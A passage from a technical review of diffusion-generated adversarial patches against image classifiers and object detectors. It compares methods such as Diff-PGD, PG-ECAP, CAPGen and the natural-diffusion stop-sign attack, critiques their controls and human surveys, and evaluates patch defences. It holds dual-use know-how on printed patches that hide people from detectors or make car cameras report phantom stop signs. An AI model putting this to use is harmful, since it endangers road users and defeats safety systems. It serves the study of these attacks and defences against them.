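where $f$ is the classifier, $y$ the correct label and $l$ the loss. The gradient passes back through the denoising, as in the 2023 version of Diffusion to Confusion. In the main experiments the attack takes 10 rounds, no pixel value changes by more than 16 out of 255, and the clean-up uses only the last 3 of 50 DDIM steps.

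Xue and colleagues' method differs from Diffusion to Confusion mainly in the amount of noise. They recommend $0.1T$ to $0.3T$, below the range Lin and colleagues chose, because they want to keep the original photograph. BadPatch also keeps a given picture but starts at a high noise level, so it needs inversion.

Diff-PGD produces a stored picture, which stays within the pixel bound, and a cleaned copy, which looks more natural. Xue and colleagues tested both on a ResNet-50 classifier that first purifies its input with a diffusion model. Ordinary PGD succeeded 35% of the time, the cleaned copy 72% and the stored picture 88%. Diff-PGD has an advantage in this test because it trains through a shorter version of the same purification. On four other classifiers with the same protection, neither picture succeeded more than 38% of the time, though both still did so more often than PGD. In a survey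 of 87 people, participants picked Diff-PGD's pictures as realistic more often than PGD's, but these were whole digital images, not patches.

Xue and colleagues also use the clean-up to simplify attacks with a chosen style. Earlier methods had to balance the losses for the attack, the style and the smoothness of the picture in a single weighted sum. Diff-PGD first paints the style onto part of a photograph without considering the classifier, then attacks that part and relies on the diffusion model to keep it realistic. To protect the rest of the photograph, it replaces everything outside the mask with the original, at the matching noise level, at every denoising step. This is stricter than BadPatch's mask, which blocks direct changes to the background latent but lets the network redraw it.

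For printed patches, the variant Diff-Phys removes the pixel bound and uses a stronger clean-up that runs the last 2 of 10 diffusion steps. It trains the patch on photographs of the target object, placing it at random positions and varying its size from 0.8 to 1.2 times the original and its brightness from 0.5 to 1.5 times. Xue and colleagues turned a picture of a green apple into a patch for a computer mouse, and a picture of a cat into a patch meant to make a classifier label a backpack as a Yorkshire terrier. They printed both on a home printer and photographed them with a phone. The classifier labelled the mouse an artichoke and the backpack a Yorkshire terrier, and ten further views of each object gave similar results. Xue and colleagues report no success rate. The task is also easier than hiding a person from a detector, because a classifier gives the whole image one label and the animal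 picture only has to affect that label more than the backpack does.

### Describing the scene in a prompt

A patch that looks like a realistic cat can still attract attention in a forest. Li and colleagues, whose attention-map loss keeps a patch close to its prompt, use the prompt to describe the surroundings in a method called Prompt-Guided Environmentally Consistent Adversarial Patch (PG-ECAP). For a forest, the prompt specifies leaf-like green colours, and Stable Diffusion 2 generates the patch from this prompt in 7 denoising steps.

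The second of their two alignment losses compares the finished latent $z_0$ with the one from before the attack:

$$L_{latent} = 1 - e^{-(z_0 - z_0^{initial})^2}$$

This loss flattens out for large changes. It is 0.22 when a latent value moves by 0.5, 0.63 when it moves by 1, and 0.98 when it moves by 2. Its slope falls from 0.78 at 0.5 to 0.07 at 2, so the loss limits small changes but has little effect on a value that has already moved far. This may let a few parts of the picture change completely while most stay the same. The attention-map loss also has a much larger weight in the total, 5 compared with 0.1 for this loss.

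Li and colleagues trained a PG-ECAP patch on each of six detectors and tested it on that same detector. The average mAP, where lower means a stronger attack, was 27.09, compared with 34.24 for NAP and 28.69 for DAP, which edits a reference image's pixels directly. A grey patch gave 66.02 and random noise 66.96. Results varied widely between detectors. PG-ECAP was strongest on YOLOv2, YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN, but on YOLOv5 its mAP was 16.00, against 5.95 for NAP, and DAP was best on the remaining two. The comparison lacks an unoptimised leaf pattern, which would be a better control than a grey patch.

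They describe transfer between detectors as strong, citing a patch trained on YOLOv4. With that patch, mAP averaged 41.75 on three other YOLO detectors, almost as low as the 40.76 on YOLOv4. But the two figures are close partly because the attack on YOLOv4 was weak. With a patch trained on YOLOv2, mAP was 9.70 on YOLOv2 and averaged 48.16 on the other three.

Li and colleagues put patches from nine methods on computer-generated T-shirts and asked ten people to rate from 1 to 7 how well each shirt matched a green natural background. PG-ECAP averaged 5.56, and the next best method averaged 3.00. This result was likely, since Li and colleagues had asked for green and most of the other patches weren't made for a particular background. The test didn't include a plain green shirt, so we don't know how much making the patch adversarial worsened the match.

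Two other prompts, for a desert grid and an ocean-like pattern, gave an average mAP of 19.9 on YOLOv5, compared with 16.00 for the leaf pattern and 91.5 without a patch, so the attack doesn't seem to depend on one particular pattern. It doesn't depend on the background either, so matching the pattern to the scene only affects what people notice. When Li and colleagues filmed a printed leaf-pattern shirt, YOLOv5 missed the wearer in 92.75% of frames in woodland and 95.59% in a lobby.

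PG-ECAP uses only a text prompt to describe the surroundings and never processes an image of the scene during the attack. The result therefore depends on what the model associates with "leaf-like green", which may not match the green of a particular woodland. Each new location requires a new prompt and another full optimisation.

### Copying colours from the scene

*CAPGen* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024), which involved four of the same researchers, uses no diffusion model and takes the colours from photographs of the scene. It groups all the pixels of these photographs into three clusters with the K-means algorithm, and the cluster centres become the base colours $c_1$, $c_2$ and $c_3$. The attack then chooses which of the three to use at each point of the patch.

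Choosing one of three colours is not a differentiable operation, so the optimiser adjusts probabilities $m_{ijk}$ for the three colours at position $(i,j)$. The colour there is

$$t_{ij} = \sum_{k=1}^{3} c_k\, r_k, \qquad r_k = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{\log m_{ijk}}{\tau}\right)$$

At a temperature of $\tau = 0.1$, the softmax raises each probability to the tenth power and rescales the results to add up to 1. Probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 become weights of about 0.994, 0.006 and 0.0001, so the pixel takes almost exactly the first colour. The patch looks like camouflage, with no recognisable subject.

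To adapt such a patch to a new scene, CAPGen keeps the pattern and replaces the three colours. This needs no further optimisation, but it works only if the detector responds more to the pattern than to the colours.

### Does the pattern matter more than the colours?

Li and colleagues tested this on the INRIA images with six detectors, training and testing on the same detector each time. They used two three-colour palettes. The table gives the average mAP for each palette, compared with 89.47 without a patch.

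| Patch | Palette 1 | Palette 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel-optimised patch, recoloured with the palette | 22.92 | 26.08 |
| Pattern optimised with the palette fixed | 48.04 | 48.15 |
| Palette colours in a random arrangement | 82.38 | 82.18 |

The original pixel-optimised patch, with free colours, scored 19.58, and a plain grey patch scored 81.84. Recolouring the optimised patch therefore raises its score by 3 to 7 points, while scrambling the arrangement makes it no more effective than grey. This is good evidence that the pattern matters more than the colours on average. Results were similar on images of vehicles, where the original scored 20.34, the patch recoloured with palette 1 scored 21.88 and grey scored 47.73.

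Li and colleagues emphasise a different comparison, between the recoloured patch at 22.92 and the pattern optimised with fixed colours at 48.04, and treat the difference as the effect of pattern versus colour. But both patches have optimised patterns in the same three colours. The fixed-colour search could have found the recoloured pattern, so its worse result suggests that it got stuck. A low temperature could cause this, since the gradient almost vanishes once a pixel is almost entirely one colour. On two other detectors, FCOS and RetinaNet, the same comparison gave averages of 6.22 and 9.78, so the large gap isn't general.

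Colour still matters for some detectors. On YOLOv3, recolouring raised mAP from 33.73 to 39.90 with one palette and to 51.10 with the other. Recolouring can hurt transfer more. A patch trained on YOLOv5s gave an mAP of 58.75 on YOLOv4 in its original colours but 86.36 after recolouring, slightly worse than grey at 83.47. A patch recoloured for a new scene may therefore not work on every detector it worked on before.

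The palettes in these tests were also random, and included a vivid green and a purple. Real scenes often have duller, more similar colours, such as the greys and whites of a snowfield. If two base colours are nearly the same, the boundaries between them almost disappear, and part of the pattern is lost. Li and colleagues photographed coats evading YOLOv5s in a snowfield and among shrubs, but gave no success rate for these scenes. Adding colours to the palette tended to strengthen the attack, so a patch limited to a few similar colours may lose more than the 3 to 7 points in the table.

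## Does a generated picture fool a detector before any optimisation?

A detector can miss a person wearing a patch because the patch covers part of the body, because the picture's ordinary content interferes with detection, or because the optimisation has exploited a weakness in the detector. An attack score combines all three effects, and unoptimised controls help to separate them. A plain or noisy patch shows roughly how much of the score comes from covering the body, and the picture before optimisation shows how much its ordinary content adds.

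### How much does each step add?

In the BadPatch tests, YOLOv3 missed 16.5% of people with a plain grey patch, 29.7% with the unoptimised source picture and 70.4% with the patch optimised on YOLOv3. The source picture raised the miss rate by 13.2 percentage points over the grey patch, and optimisation raised it by another 40.7. Wang and colleagues don't report how many people YOLOv3 misses without any patch, so the 16.5% may include people it would have missed anyway.

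The same subtraction is possible for other tests, using the drop in mAP where there is no ASR.

| Test | Grey or noisy patch | Unoptimised picture | Optimised patch | Added by picture | Added by optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadPatch, YOLOv3 (ASR) | 16.5% | 29.7% | 70.4% | 13.2 | 40.7 |
| BadPatch, average of 11 detectors (ASR) | 18.8% | 26.7% | 60.0% | 7.9 | 33.3 |
| Diffusion to Confusion, average of 9 detectors (mAP) | 72.78 | 66.21 | 21.09 | 6.57 | 45.12 |
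| AdvLogo, average of 6 detectors (mAP) | not reported | 73.92 | 44.13 | unknown | 29.79 |

The optimised scores for BadPatch and Diffusion to Confusion are white-box, while AdvLogo's are for a patch trained on a seventh detector, YOLOv2. Wherever the comparison is possible, optimisation adds far more to the attack's effect than the generated picture does, so these attacks exploit the detectors.

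The raw scores overstate what the methods achieve. The optimised patches of Lin and colleagues lower the score by 78.91 points from a clean 100%, but an ordinary generated picture already lowers it by 33.79 points, or 43% of that drop. For AdvLogo the share is 47% (26.08 of 55.87 points). Miao and colleagues didn't test a grey or noisy patch, so we can't tell how much of the 26.08-point drop comes from covering part of the object.

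### There is no neutral way to cover a person

The picture's effect is less clear than the table suggests, because it depends on the control. On YOLOv4-tiny, Lin and colleagues measured an mAP of 78.15 with random noise and 63.84 with the unoptimised picture. But Hu and colleagues had measured 64.74 on the same detector with a grey square and 59.66 with a white one. If the patches were the same size, the generated picture lowered mAP slightly more than the grey square and less than the white one. On YOLOv7-tiny, even noise lowered mAP more than the picture did, to 48.81 compared with 59.10.

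BadPatch has a similar problem on DETR, a transformer-based detector. The source picture's ASR of 33.6% is slightly below the grey patch's 34.4%, which suggests that the picture adds nothing. But the picture has an irregular outline, and it adds 7.7 points when compared with random noise also cut to an irregular outline, which scored 25.9%.

BadPatch gives a more reliable estimate of the effect of optimisation than Lin and colleagues do, because its control is the picture from which the attack started. Lin and colleagues used one unoptimised picture as the control for all nine of their patches, and a picture of a different subject might have given a different baseline.

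### Why transfer scores need controls most

When a patch is tested on a detector it wasn't trained on, the optimisation usually contributes less, while covering part of the object contributes as much as before. Lin and colleagues' weakest case is the patch trained on YOLOv4. The other eight detectors' mAP averages 60.39 with this patch and 66.54 with the unoptimised picture, so the optimisation accounts for only about 6 of the almost 40 points lost.

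Optimising a picture for one detector can make it less effective against another. The BadPatch patch optimised for YOLOv12s has an ASR of 27.4% on DETR, 6.2 percentage points lower than that of the unoptimised source picture.

Wang and colleagues also re-tested AdvART, an earlier method for making patches that look like art. It scored lower than their untouched source picture on all 11 detectors, including YOLOv4-tiny, which it was trained for (33.9% against 36.9%). Compared only with the grey patch, which scored 30.0%, AdvART would have looked mildly successful. The test may be unfair to AdvART, since its own starting picture might have scored even lower, but it shows that a score in the thirties on YOLOv4-tiny is weak evidence that a patch method works.

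### Stop signs that people don't call stop signs

An ordinary generated picture does little to hide a person from a detector, but it can be much more effective at making a detector report an object that people would say isn't there. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018) introduced a "creation attack", in which optimised stickers make a detector report stop signs that don't exist. Sato, Yue and colleagues (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Diffusion Models*, found that some generated pictures have this effect without optimisation, and called this the natural denoising diffusion (NDD) attack.

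The attacker names the object in the prompt but asks for a version without the features people use to recognise it. Sato and colleagues chose four such features: shape, colour, text and pattern. A prompt might ask for a blue stop sign, or a square one. For stop signs, they tested all 16 combinations of kept and removed features, with 50 pictures for each, and ran five detectors on the pictures at a confidence threshold of 0.5. A picture counted as detected if the detector reported at least one stop sign. The table gives the average over the five detectors.

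| Feature removed in the prompt | DALL-E 2 | Stable Diffusion 2 | DeepFloyd IF |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 74% | 98% |
| Shape | 86% | 37% | 66% |
| Colour | 87% | 67% | 88% |
| Text | 82% | 68% | 88% |
| Pattern | 51% | 68% | 82% |
| All four | 6% | 28% | 32% |

Removing one feature usually leaves most detections in place, but removing all four does not, and the effect varies greatly by detector. YOLOv5 detected no stop signs in the DALL-E 2 and DeepFloyd pictures that lacked all four features, while YOLOv3 detected one in 60% of those DeepFloyd pictures.

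Other objects gave equally uneven results. The 2024 supplement to *Intriguing Properties of Diffusion Models* reports rates with every feature removed of 4%, 3% and 47% for fire hydrants and 9%, 53% and 26% for horses, with the generators in the same order. Asking for an oddly shaped horse made detection more likely with all three generators, so the prompt may not have removed whatever the detectors use to find horses.

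A generator can ignore part of its prompt, and if it draws a normal stop sign, the detector is right to report one. Sato and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't check every picture. They also didn't test photographs or drawings of real objects with the same features changed. The detectors were trained on 80 kinds of object, so "stop sign" may be the closest available label for a red octagon that says "hello". Sato and colleagues reply that blue, purple and non-octagonal pictures also trigger detections, which is harder to explain that way.

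### What did people see?

Sato and colleagues asked 82 people whether the object was in each picture. They used three pictures per prompt, each of which had fooled at least one detector. When DeepFloyd had changed the text on a stop sign, only 7% said they saw a stop sign. This result is the basis of the paper's main claim, that the attack has an 88% detection rate while being "stealthy" to 93% of people.

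The controls weaken this claim. Only 65% of participants saw a stop sign in real photographs of stop signs, and 56% saw one in DeepFloyd's pictures from the plain prompt. Changing the text therefore lowered recognition by 49 points, not 93. The 88% also comes from all 50 pictures for that prompt, while the 93% comes from three selected ones.

It is also unclear what a "no" meant. Someone may recognise a blue stop sign but answer "no" because real stop signs are red. Only 11% said yes when the colour had changed, which seems too low to be explained by people failing to recognise a familiar object. "Stealthy" here means only that people don't take the picture for a stop sign. A large blue sign could still attract attention, which a naturalistic patch is meant to avoid.

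### Eleven prints in front of a Tesla

Sato and colleagues printed 11 pictures on ordinary paper, taped the sheets together and showed them to the windscreen cameras of a Tesla Model 3. The car's display showed a stop sign for eight of the 11. Nobody had optimised the pictures against Tesla's system, so the result is good evidence that the effect can survive printing and carry over to a commercial detector.

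Sato and colleagues chose the 11 pictures for their high confidence scores on digital detectors, especially YOLOv5, the hardest to fool, so the 73% success rate can't be assumed to hold for such pictures in general. Even for pictures selected this way, 8 successes out of 11 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 39% to 94%. Most of the successful prints needed a carefully designed prompt, according to the supplement. Two exceptions came from Google Duet, which was given only the words "stop sign" and produced something that Sato and colleagues say doesn't look like one. DeepFloyd had the highest detection rates in the digital tests, but its only print failed.

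The prints also worked less well at other distances, and Sato and colleagues doubt that they are an immediate threat to a fast-moving car. Later papers disagree about how well such pictures work in the real world. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) cites the NDD work for the claim that generated images "inherently possess strong physical-world robustness". *MAGIC* (2024), by contrast, began from practical obstacles its researchers met when they tried to deploy NDD pictures. Ji and colleagues' work on viewing angles partly replicates the NDD work, because its prompts come from a pool of 39 in the NDD dataset. They found that only a minority of prompts work well, which fits Sato and colleagues' caution better than the claim of inherent robustness.

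### Are non-robust features the cause?

Sato and colleagues' explanation rests on non-robust features, an idea from Andrew Ilyas and colleagues. These are patterns that help to predict an object's label but mean nothing to people. For example, photographs of stop signs might share a faint texture that nobody notices. Training a detector only to give correct answers does nothing to stop it from using that texture. A diffusion model trained to imitate photographs may reproduce the texture whenever the prompt contains "stop sign", even if the generated sign is blue and square.

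To test this, Sato and colleagues trained two copies of the classifier ResNet-50, one on ordinary cropped photographs and the other on "robustified" versions, processed to keep only the robust features. If non-robust features explain the attack, the robustified classifier should lose more accuracy when the prompt removes the features that people use.

| Pictures | Accuracy lost, normal classifier | Accuracy lost, robustified classifier |
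|---|---|---|
| Stop signs, DALL-E 2 | 30 points | 66 points |
| Stop signs, Stable Diffusion 2 | 14 points | 20 points |
| Stop signs, DeepFloyd IF | 2 points | 8 points |
| Fire hydrants, DALL-E 2 | 58 points | 56 points |
| Fire hydrants, Stable Diffusion 2 | 58 points | 54 points |
| Fire hydrants, DeepFloyd IF | 10 points | 62 points |

The averages for both objects support the explanation, but each depends mainly on one generator, DALL-E 2 for stop signs and DeepFloyd for hydrants. For hydrant pictures from the other generators, the robustified classifier lost slightly less than the normal one. The test failed for horses because the robustified classifier recognised only 26% of them even with the plain prompt.

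The remaining accuracy is also a problem for the explanation based on non-robust features. With all four features removed from the prompt, the robustified classifier still labelled 61% of the stop-sign pictures as stop signs, compared with 78% for the normal classifier. For DeepFloyd, it was 92%. Either the processing left many non-robust features in the training photographs, or the pictures still contained robust evidence of a stop sign. Non-robust features probably contribute, but this experiment doesn't show that they are the main cause, and Sato and colleagues say it can't settle the question.

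They also tested one other explanation, that the generators and detectors had learned the same quirks from shared training images. They split three small image datasets in half and trained a diffusion model and a classifier on each half. The classifiers were about as accurate on pictures from the diffusion model trained on the other half as on pictures from the one trained on their own half. On CIFAR-10, the hardest of the three, accuracy was 71% and 67% with the same half and 64% and 67% with different halves. This makes it unlikely that the effect depends on particular shared images. But two halves of one dataset have the same general biases, and the prompts in this test didn't remove any features.

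### Do newer image generators show the effect?

Sato and colleagues report a large difference between diffusion models and an older generator, BigSleep, which uses CLIP to steer a GAN towards a prompt. Detectors found stop signs in only 7.5% of BigSleep's pictures. But only 4% of people saw a stop sign in its pictures from the plain prompt, so it may have been bad at drawing them. Some of its pictures still fooled detectors, and Sato and colleagues suspect that CLIP's guidance caused this, not anything particular to the GAN. If so, the effect may depend as much on how a generator connects words to images as on diffusion.

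Whether pictures from recent generators fool detectors is an open question. The NDD dataset includes pictures from DALL-E 3 and Midjourney, but the published detection rates cover only DALL-E 2, Stable Diffusion 2 and DeepFloyd IF, which date from 2022 and 2023. A newer model that follows its prompt more closely should remove the requested features more completely, which lowered detection in these tests. But a model that imitates photographs better might also reproduce more of the patterns that only detectors use, which could raise detection. YOLOv8, the newer detector, was generally easier to fool than YOLOv5, particularly with pictures from DALL-E 2.

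## Do people find diffusion patches more natural than GAN patches?

In the most direct comparison, Lin and colleagues surveyed 114 people about patches from Diffusion to Confusion, NAP and other methods. The participants clearly preferred the diffusion patches, but the survey used very few pictures and showed each patch on its own instead of on a person.

### A survey of 114 people

The participants first saw examples of what the researchers meant by a naturalistic patch, then labelled a series of pictures as natural or unnatural. LAP, in the table below, is an earlier method that optimises a patch within a cartoon or artistic style.

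| Picture | Share of "natural" votes | Votes out of 114 |
|---|---|---|
| LAP | 0.01% | probably 0 |
| Pixel-optimised patch of Thys and colleagues | 2.63% | 3 |
| NAP | 14.03% | 16 |
| Diffusion to Confusion | 69.29% | 79 |
| Real picture | 99.99% | probably 114 |

Three of the published shares match whole numbers of votes out of 114, so Lin and colleagues probably used one picture per method. The other two shares can't be right as printed, because one vote out of 114 is 0.88% and a share of 0.01% would take several thousand votes. These two shares most likely stand for none and all of the votes, but the appendix doesn't explain them.

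With 114 voters, the gap between NAP and Diffusion to Confusion is too large to be explained by chance in who voted. The 95% confidence intervals are about 9% to 22% for NAP and 60% to 77% for Diffusion to Confusion. But these intervals don't account for the choice of pictures, which the researchers made. If each method had one picture, we can't tell from the survey how much the result would change with another patch from the same method.

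The second half of the survey gives a better idea of this variation. Each question showed a NAP patch next to a diffusion patch trained on the same detector, and participants chose the more natural one. On average 80.8% chose the diffusion patch, but the share depended on the pair:

| Detector | Share preferring the diffusion patch |
|---|---|
| YOLOv4 | 93.0% |
| YOLOv3 | 92.1% |
| YOLOv4-tiny | 86.8% |
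| YOLOv2 | 85.1% |
| YOLOv3-tiny | 64.0% |
| Faster R-CNN | 64.0% |

These percentages also match whole numbers out of 114, so there was probably one pair per detector. Even 64.0%, or 73 people, would be unlikely if everyone had guessed. Most people found the diffusion patch more natural in all six comparisons, although two were fairly close.

Lin and colleagues also chose diffusion patches that lowered mAP about as much as NAP's patches did, or more, so weaker attacks can't explain the preference for diffusion patches. A weaker attack usually leaves a picture looking better, as He and colleagues found when they varied the guidance scale.

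In a third task, participants ranked three pictures from most to least natural. The diffusion patches again did better than the earlier methods. Some participants ranked one above a real picture, although nearly everyone had accepted the real picture in the yes-or-no task. A generated patch can apparently rank above a real picture and still fail to convince almost a third of people when they judge it alone.

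### Is the generator responsible?

The survey compares two complete methods, which differ in more than the type of generator. Stable Diffusion is newer than NAP's BigGAN, makes larger pictures and accepts detailed instructions. Lin and colleagues asked for "A high quality photo of a Pomeranian, clean background" and added a negative prompt, a list of things to avoid, which included "bad anatomy" and "deformed". Patches from a newer GAN with similar control might also look better than NAP's.

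The survey also has no ratings of the generated pictures before optimisation. If participants had rated the dog before the attack too, we would know how much of the 30-point gap to the real picture comes from Stable Diffusion and how much from the optimisation. The same ratings for NAP would show whether its generator starts with a worse picture or the attack damages the picture more.

### Diff-NAT's best patch is an exception

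Yan and colleagues asked 45 people to choose the four most natural patches from a set of 16. Six of the 16 came from Diff-NAT, two from NAP, five from other diffusion methods (two each from Diffusion to Confusion and AdvLogo, one from PG-ECAP) and three from methods without a generator. Someone choosing at random would pick any given patch 25% of the time.

Diff-NAT's patch for YOLOv3 received 34 of 45 possible votes (75.56%), which Yan and colleagues use as their main evidence of naturalness. They also report that six of their patches ranked in the top nine. The other eight patches in the top nine, five from Diff-NAT and three from other methods, each received between 12 and 17 votes (26.67% to 37.78%).

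Diff-NAT's patches still did better on average, with 17 to 19 votes each, depending on which places in the top nine they took, compared with 7 to 8 for the other ten patches. Without the YOLOv3 patch, Diff-NAT's average falls to 14 to 16 votes. The typical Diff-NAT patch is therefore only slightly more popular than it would be if people chose at random, and the 75.56% applies to one unusually successful patch.

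A patch's score in this survey also depends on the other patches in the set, because each participant had only four votes. A natural-looking patch could lose votes if several others looked more natural. The 75.56% is therefore not comparable with the 69.29% for Diffusion to Confusion, where participants could call every picture natural. The survey is also weak evidence about GANs in general, because the set included only two NAP patches.

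### What automatic scores miss

Surveys take time, so researchers often use a program to score their patches. Lin and colleagues compared noise levels using the CLIP similarity between a patch and its starting picture, but this score can fall simply because the subject has changed. For example, Diff-NAT would score poorly whenever it turned a dog into a convincing bird.

The description-based score that Wang and colleagues use for BadPatch can miss distortions that leave the subject recognisable. AdvLogo's aesthetic score is higher for attractive pictures, but an attractive picture on someone's chest may draw more attention than a dull one.

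*Towards Benchmarking and Assessing Visual Naturalness of Physical World Adversarial Attacks* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) also gives a reason to distrust neural networks as judges of adversarial pictures. It compared 13 existing image-quality measures with human ratings using rank correlation, which is 1 when a measure puts the pictures in the same order as people do and 0 when the two orders are unrelated. The best of these measures, SSIM, a simple formula that compares the structure of two images, reached only 0.46. LPIPS, which compares images using a neural network's features, reached 0.11, and GIQA, which was designed for generated images, reached at most 0.15.

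The researchers suspect that adversarial patterns distort the features that some of these measures depend on. An attack designed to mislead one network may partly mislead another. The researchers didn't test CLIP similarity or aesthetic scores, but both also rely on a neural network's features, so they could have the same problem.

Training a network on the human ratings raised the correlation to 0.75. On 504 photographs of real scenes, the network's correlation was only 0.43. The correlation for LPIPS fell to −0.27, so LPIPS tended to give better scores to the pictures people found less natural.

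### Does a natural picture look natural in a scene?

The ratings in that study come from the Physical Attack Naturalness (PAN) dataset, which shows each attack in its surroundings. Li and colleagues made 2,688 images of simulated cars, some clean, some with ordinary painted designs and some with one of five attacks. They varied the background, lighting, viewing angle and distance. The 126 participants looked at images for 2.5 seconds each while an eye tracker recorded their gaze, then rated each image's naturalness from 1 to 5. Every image received at least ten ratings.

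PAN contains no diffusion patches. It also covers only cars, so studying patches worn by people would require new images and ratings. Lin et al. and Yan et al. both designed their own surveys, but PAN's findings are still relevant to interpreting those surveys.

Even the attack rated most natural averaged 2.77, compared with 3.93 for a clean car. Two of the five attacks had earlier been presented as more natural than others, but they also scored far below the clean cars. Li and colleagues surveyed 48 papers on physical attacks and found that 20 contained claims that an attack was natural or stealthy. Eleven of the 20 had no experiment to support the claim, and only five had tested it on people.

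The setting also changed which attack looked more natural. UPC, one of the five, starts from a natural picture and, as Wang and colleagues explain, limits how far each pixel can change. Overall, it looked more natural than AdvCam, which imitates natural styles, but it looked less natural at a distance of 10 metres and from some angles. The ranking of two patches could likewise change between a survey form and a T-shirt, and researchers who test only one setting could choose, even by accident, the one that favours their method.

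The subject of the picture also affected ratings. Replacing UPC's bird with a cat raised its naturalness rating by 8.09%, and a further survey suggested that people judge how well the picture suits a car. Similarly, a picture of a dog looks more ordinary on a T-shirt than on a sheet of paper taped to a coat. Participants in the Diffusion to Confusion and Diff-NAT surveys judged only the picture, so their ratings can't capture this difference. PG-ECAP's raters saw patches on shirts but judged only how well the patches matched the background.

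Participants in the PAN study rated an attack as less natural when their gaze was more concentrated or they looked at the car for longer. This is a correlation, so the attack may have drawn their gaze because it looked odd. Still, it is a reason to test whether people notice a patch at all. Participants could look briefly at a street scene in which some people wear patches and others wear ordinary printed shirts, then say whether anything seemed unusual. A patch showing a bright, realistic Pomeranian might do worse in this test than in the survey.

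### Escaping software that looks for patches

A patch can also be stealthy by evading programs designed to find adversarial patches. Lin and colleagues tested this with Segment and Complete (SAC), which rarely stopped AdvLogo. On YOLOv2, SAC raised mAP from 2.68 to 24.53 for the pixel-optimised patch and from 12.06 to 16.32 for NAP. For Diffusion to Confusion, mAP stayed at 11.62. Lin and colleagues conclude that their patches are natural enough to defeat SAC, but they also point out that SAC was trained on noise-like patches. It may therefore fail to recognise a patch that resembles a dog.

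A larger test supports the second explanation. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared defences on patches trained for 11 detectors. The table gives the AP for people after each defence, so here a higher number means a better defence.

| Defence | Pixel-optimised patch | NAP | Diffusion to Confusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.89 | 73.48 | 71.23 |
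| SAC | 52.37 | 73.47 | 71.42 |
| NAPGuard | 74.36 | 81.26 | 74.01 |
| NutNet | 72.32 | 80.50 | 81.32 |
| PAD | 68.36 | 83.15 | 84.59 |

SAC barely affects either naturalistic method, so the small advantage over NAP that Lin and colleagues measured on YOLOv2 doesn't appear here. Evading SAC is also poor evidence that a patch looks natural to people, because NAP patches evade it and only 14% of Lin and colleagues' participants called a NAP patch natural.

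Newer defences do better. NutNet, which looks for blocks that differ from ordinary image data, raises AP by 10.09 points for diffusion patches and 7.02 for NAP. PAD, which looks for regions that don't belong with their surroundings, raises AP by 13.36 and 9.67 points respectively, but needs about 30 seconds per image. These gains are smaller than for the pixel-optimised patch, partly because the naturalistic patches had lowered AP less. Locating a patch more accurately doesn't always restore more AP. NAPGuard located the diffusion patches more accurately than NutNet did, but raised AP by only 2.78 points.

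Zheng and colleagues also tested why naturalistic patches are hard to detect. These patches had similar frequencies to other patches, which counts against the common explanation that they contain less fine, high-frequency detail. They differed more in their overall image statistics, both from other patches and from each other, so training a defence on one kind does little to help it detect the rest.

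Retraining supports this explanation. When Zheng and colleagues retrained the defences on a more varied set of patches, SAC's AP against Diffusion to Confusion rose from 68.50 to 76.48, and NAPGuard's rose from 71.37 to 85.71. Their training set included both NAP and Diffusion to Confusion, so the result shows that a defence can learn to handle a known method, but not how it would cope with a new diffusion method. Lin and colleagues had earlier retrained SAC on 1,000 of their own diffusion patches, and they report that this weakened their attack only slightly.

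*DISPATCH* (Ma, Aldeen and colleagues, 2025) presents a defence that uses a diffusion model and needs no example patches. It divides the image into a checkerboard of 32 by 32 cells. The model redraws the white cells using the black ones as context, then the black cells using the white ones. The program then compares the redrawn image with the original and replaces only the pixels that changed a lot. Against NAP, this raised YOLOv3's mAP from 70.7 to 84.0 and Faster R-CNN's from 71.3 to 90.6.

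Ma and colleagues didn't test patches made with diffusion models, which might be harder for this defence to detect. It relies on a patch changing more than its surroundings when a diffusion model redraws it, and a patch made by such a model may change less. They tried training NAP patches to survive the redrawing. The defence then marked less of each patch as suspicious, but the patches also lost much of their effect, and YOLOv3's mAP without any defence rose from 70.7 to as much as 82.6. Diffusion to Confusion already optimises its patches through a denoising process, so they may not face the same trade-off.

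## Do diffusion patches beat GAN patches against detectors?

Diffusion patches usually beat NAP, a GAN patch, against the detector they were trained on, though sometimes by only a fraction of a point. The evidence is mixed on other detectors. Diffusion to Confusion roughly matches NAP, while Diff-NAT clearly beats it, though only in a comparison by its own developers. Published scores for the same method also differ by more than 50 points between papers, far more than most of the claimed leads.

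### Near ties on the training detector

Lin and colleagues trained and tested patches on six detectors and report that theirs beat NAP on all six. With their patches, mAP fell to 11.62 on YOLOv2 (12.06 with NAP), 8.45 on YOLOv4-tiny (8.67) and 8.3 on YOLOv3-tiny (10.0). Yan and colleagues later reported larger leads for the same method, with an mAP of 14.95 on YOLOv4 (22.63 with NAP) and 37.71 on Faster R-CNN (42.47).

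The leads on YOLOv2 and YOLOv4-tiny are too small to credit to the generator. Each score comes from one patch, and a second run would start from different noise and produce a different patch, which could easily erase a lead of 0.22 points. None of these papers reports how much the score varies between runs, but when Miao and colleagues changed one style word in AdvLogo's prompt, the white-box score moved by 3 points for a dog and 9 for a tree.

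Matching NAP against detectors would still be a good result for Diffusion to Confusion, since most people in the surveys found its patches more natural than NAP's. Hu and colleagues claimed only "competitive attack performance" for NAP, and *Natural Adversarial Patch Generation Method Based on Latent Diffusion Model* makes the same claim for its cat patches.

### Does Diffusion to Confusion transfer better than NAP?

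Lin and colleagues also tested each patch on nine detectors. They write that their patches attack more strongly than NAP, but most of the averages in their table contradict this. The NAP patch, trained on YOLOv4-tiny, averages 36.99, where lower scores mean stronger attacks. Their nine patches each trained on a single detector average between 38.35 and 55.28. Only their ensemble patch does better than NAP, at 32.35, but it was trained on all nine detectors, so none of its scores measures transfer. Even so, NAP has the lower score on YOLOv5s (38.19 against 47.91), which was used to train the ensemble patch but not NAP.

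These averages mix transfer with white-box strength, because each includes the patch's score on its own training detector. Leaving that score out changes the order slightly:

| Patch and training detector | Average mAP, all nine detectors | Average mAP, eight other detectors |
|---|---|---|
| NAP, YOLOv4-tiny | 36.99 | 40.53 |
| Diffusion to Confusion, YOLOv5s | 38.88 | 39.58 |
| Diffusion to Confusion, YOLOv4-tiny | 38.35 | 42.08 |
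| Diffusion to Confusion, YOLOv4 | 55.28 | 60.39 |

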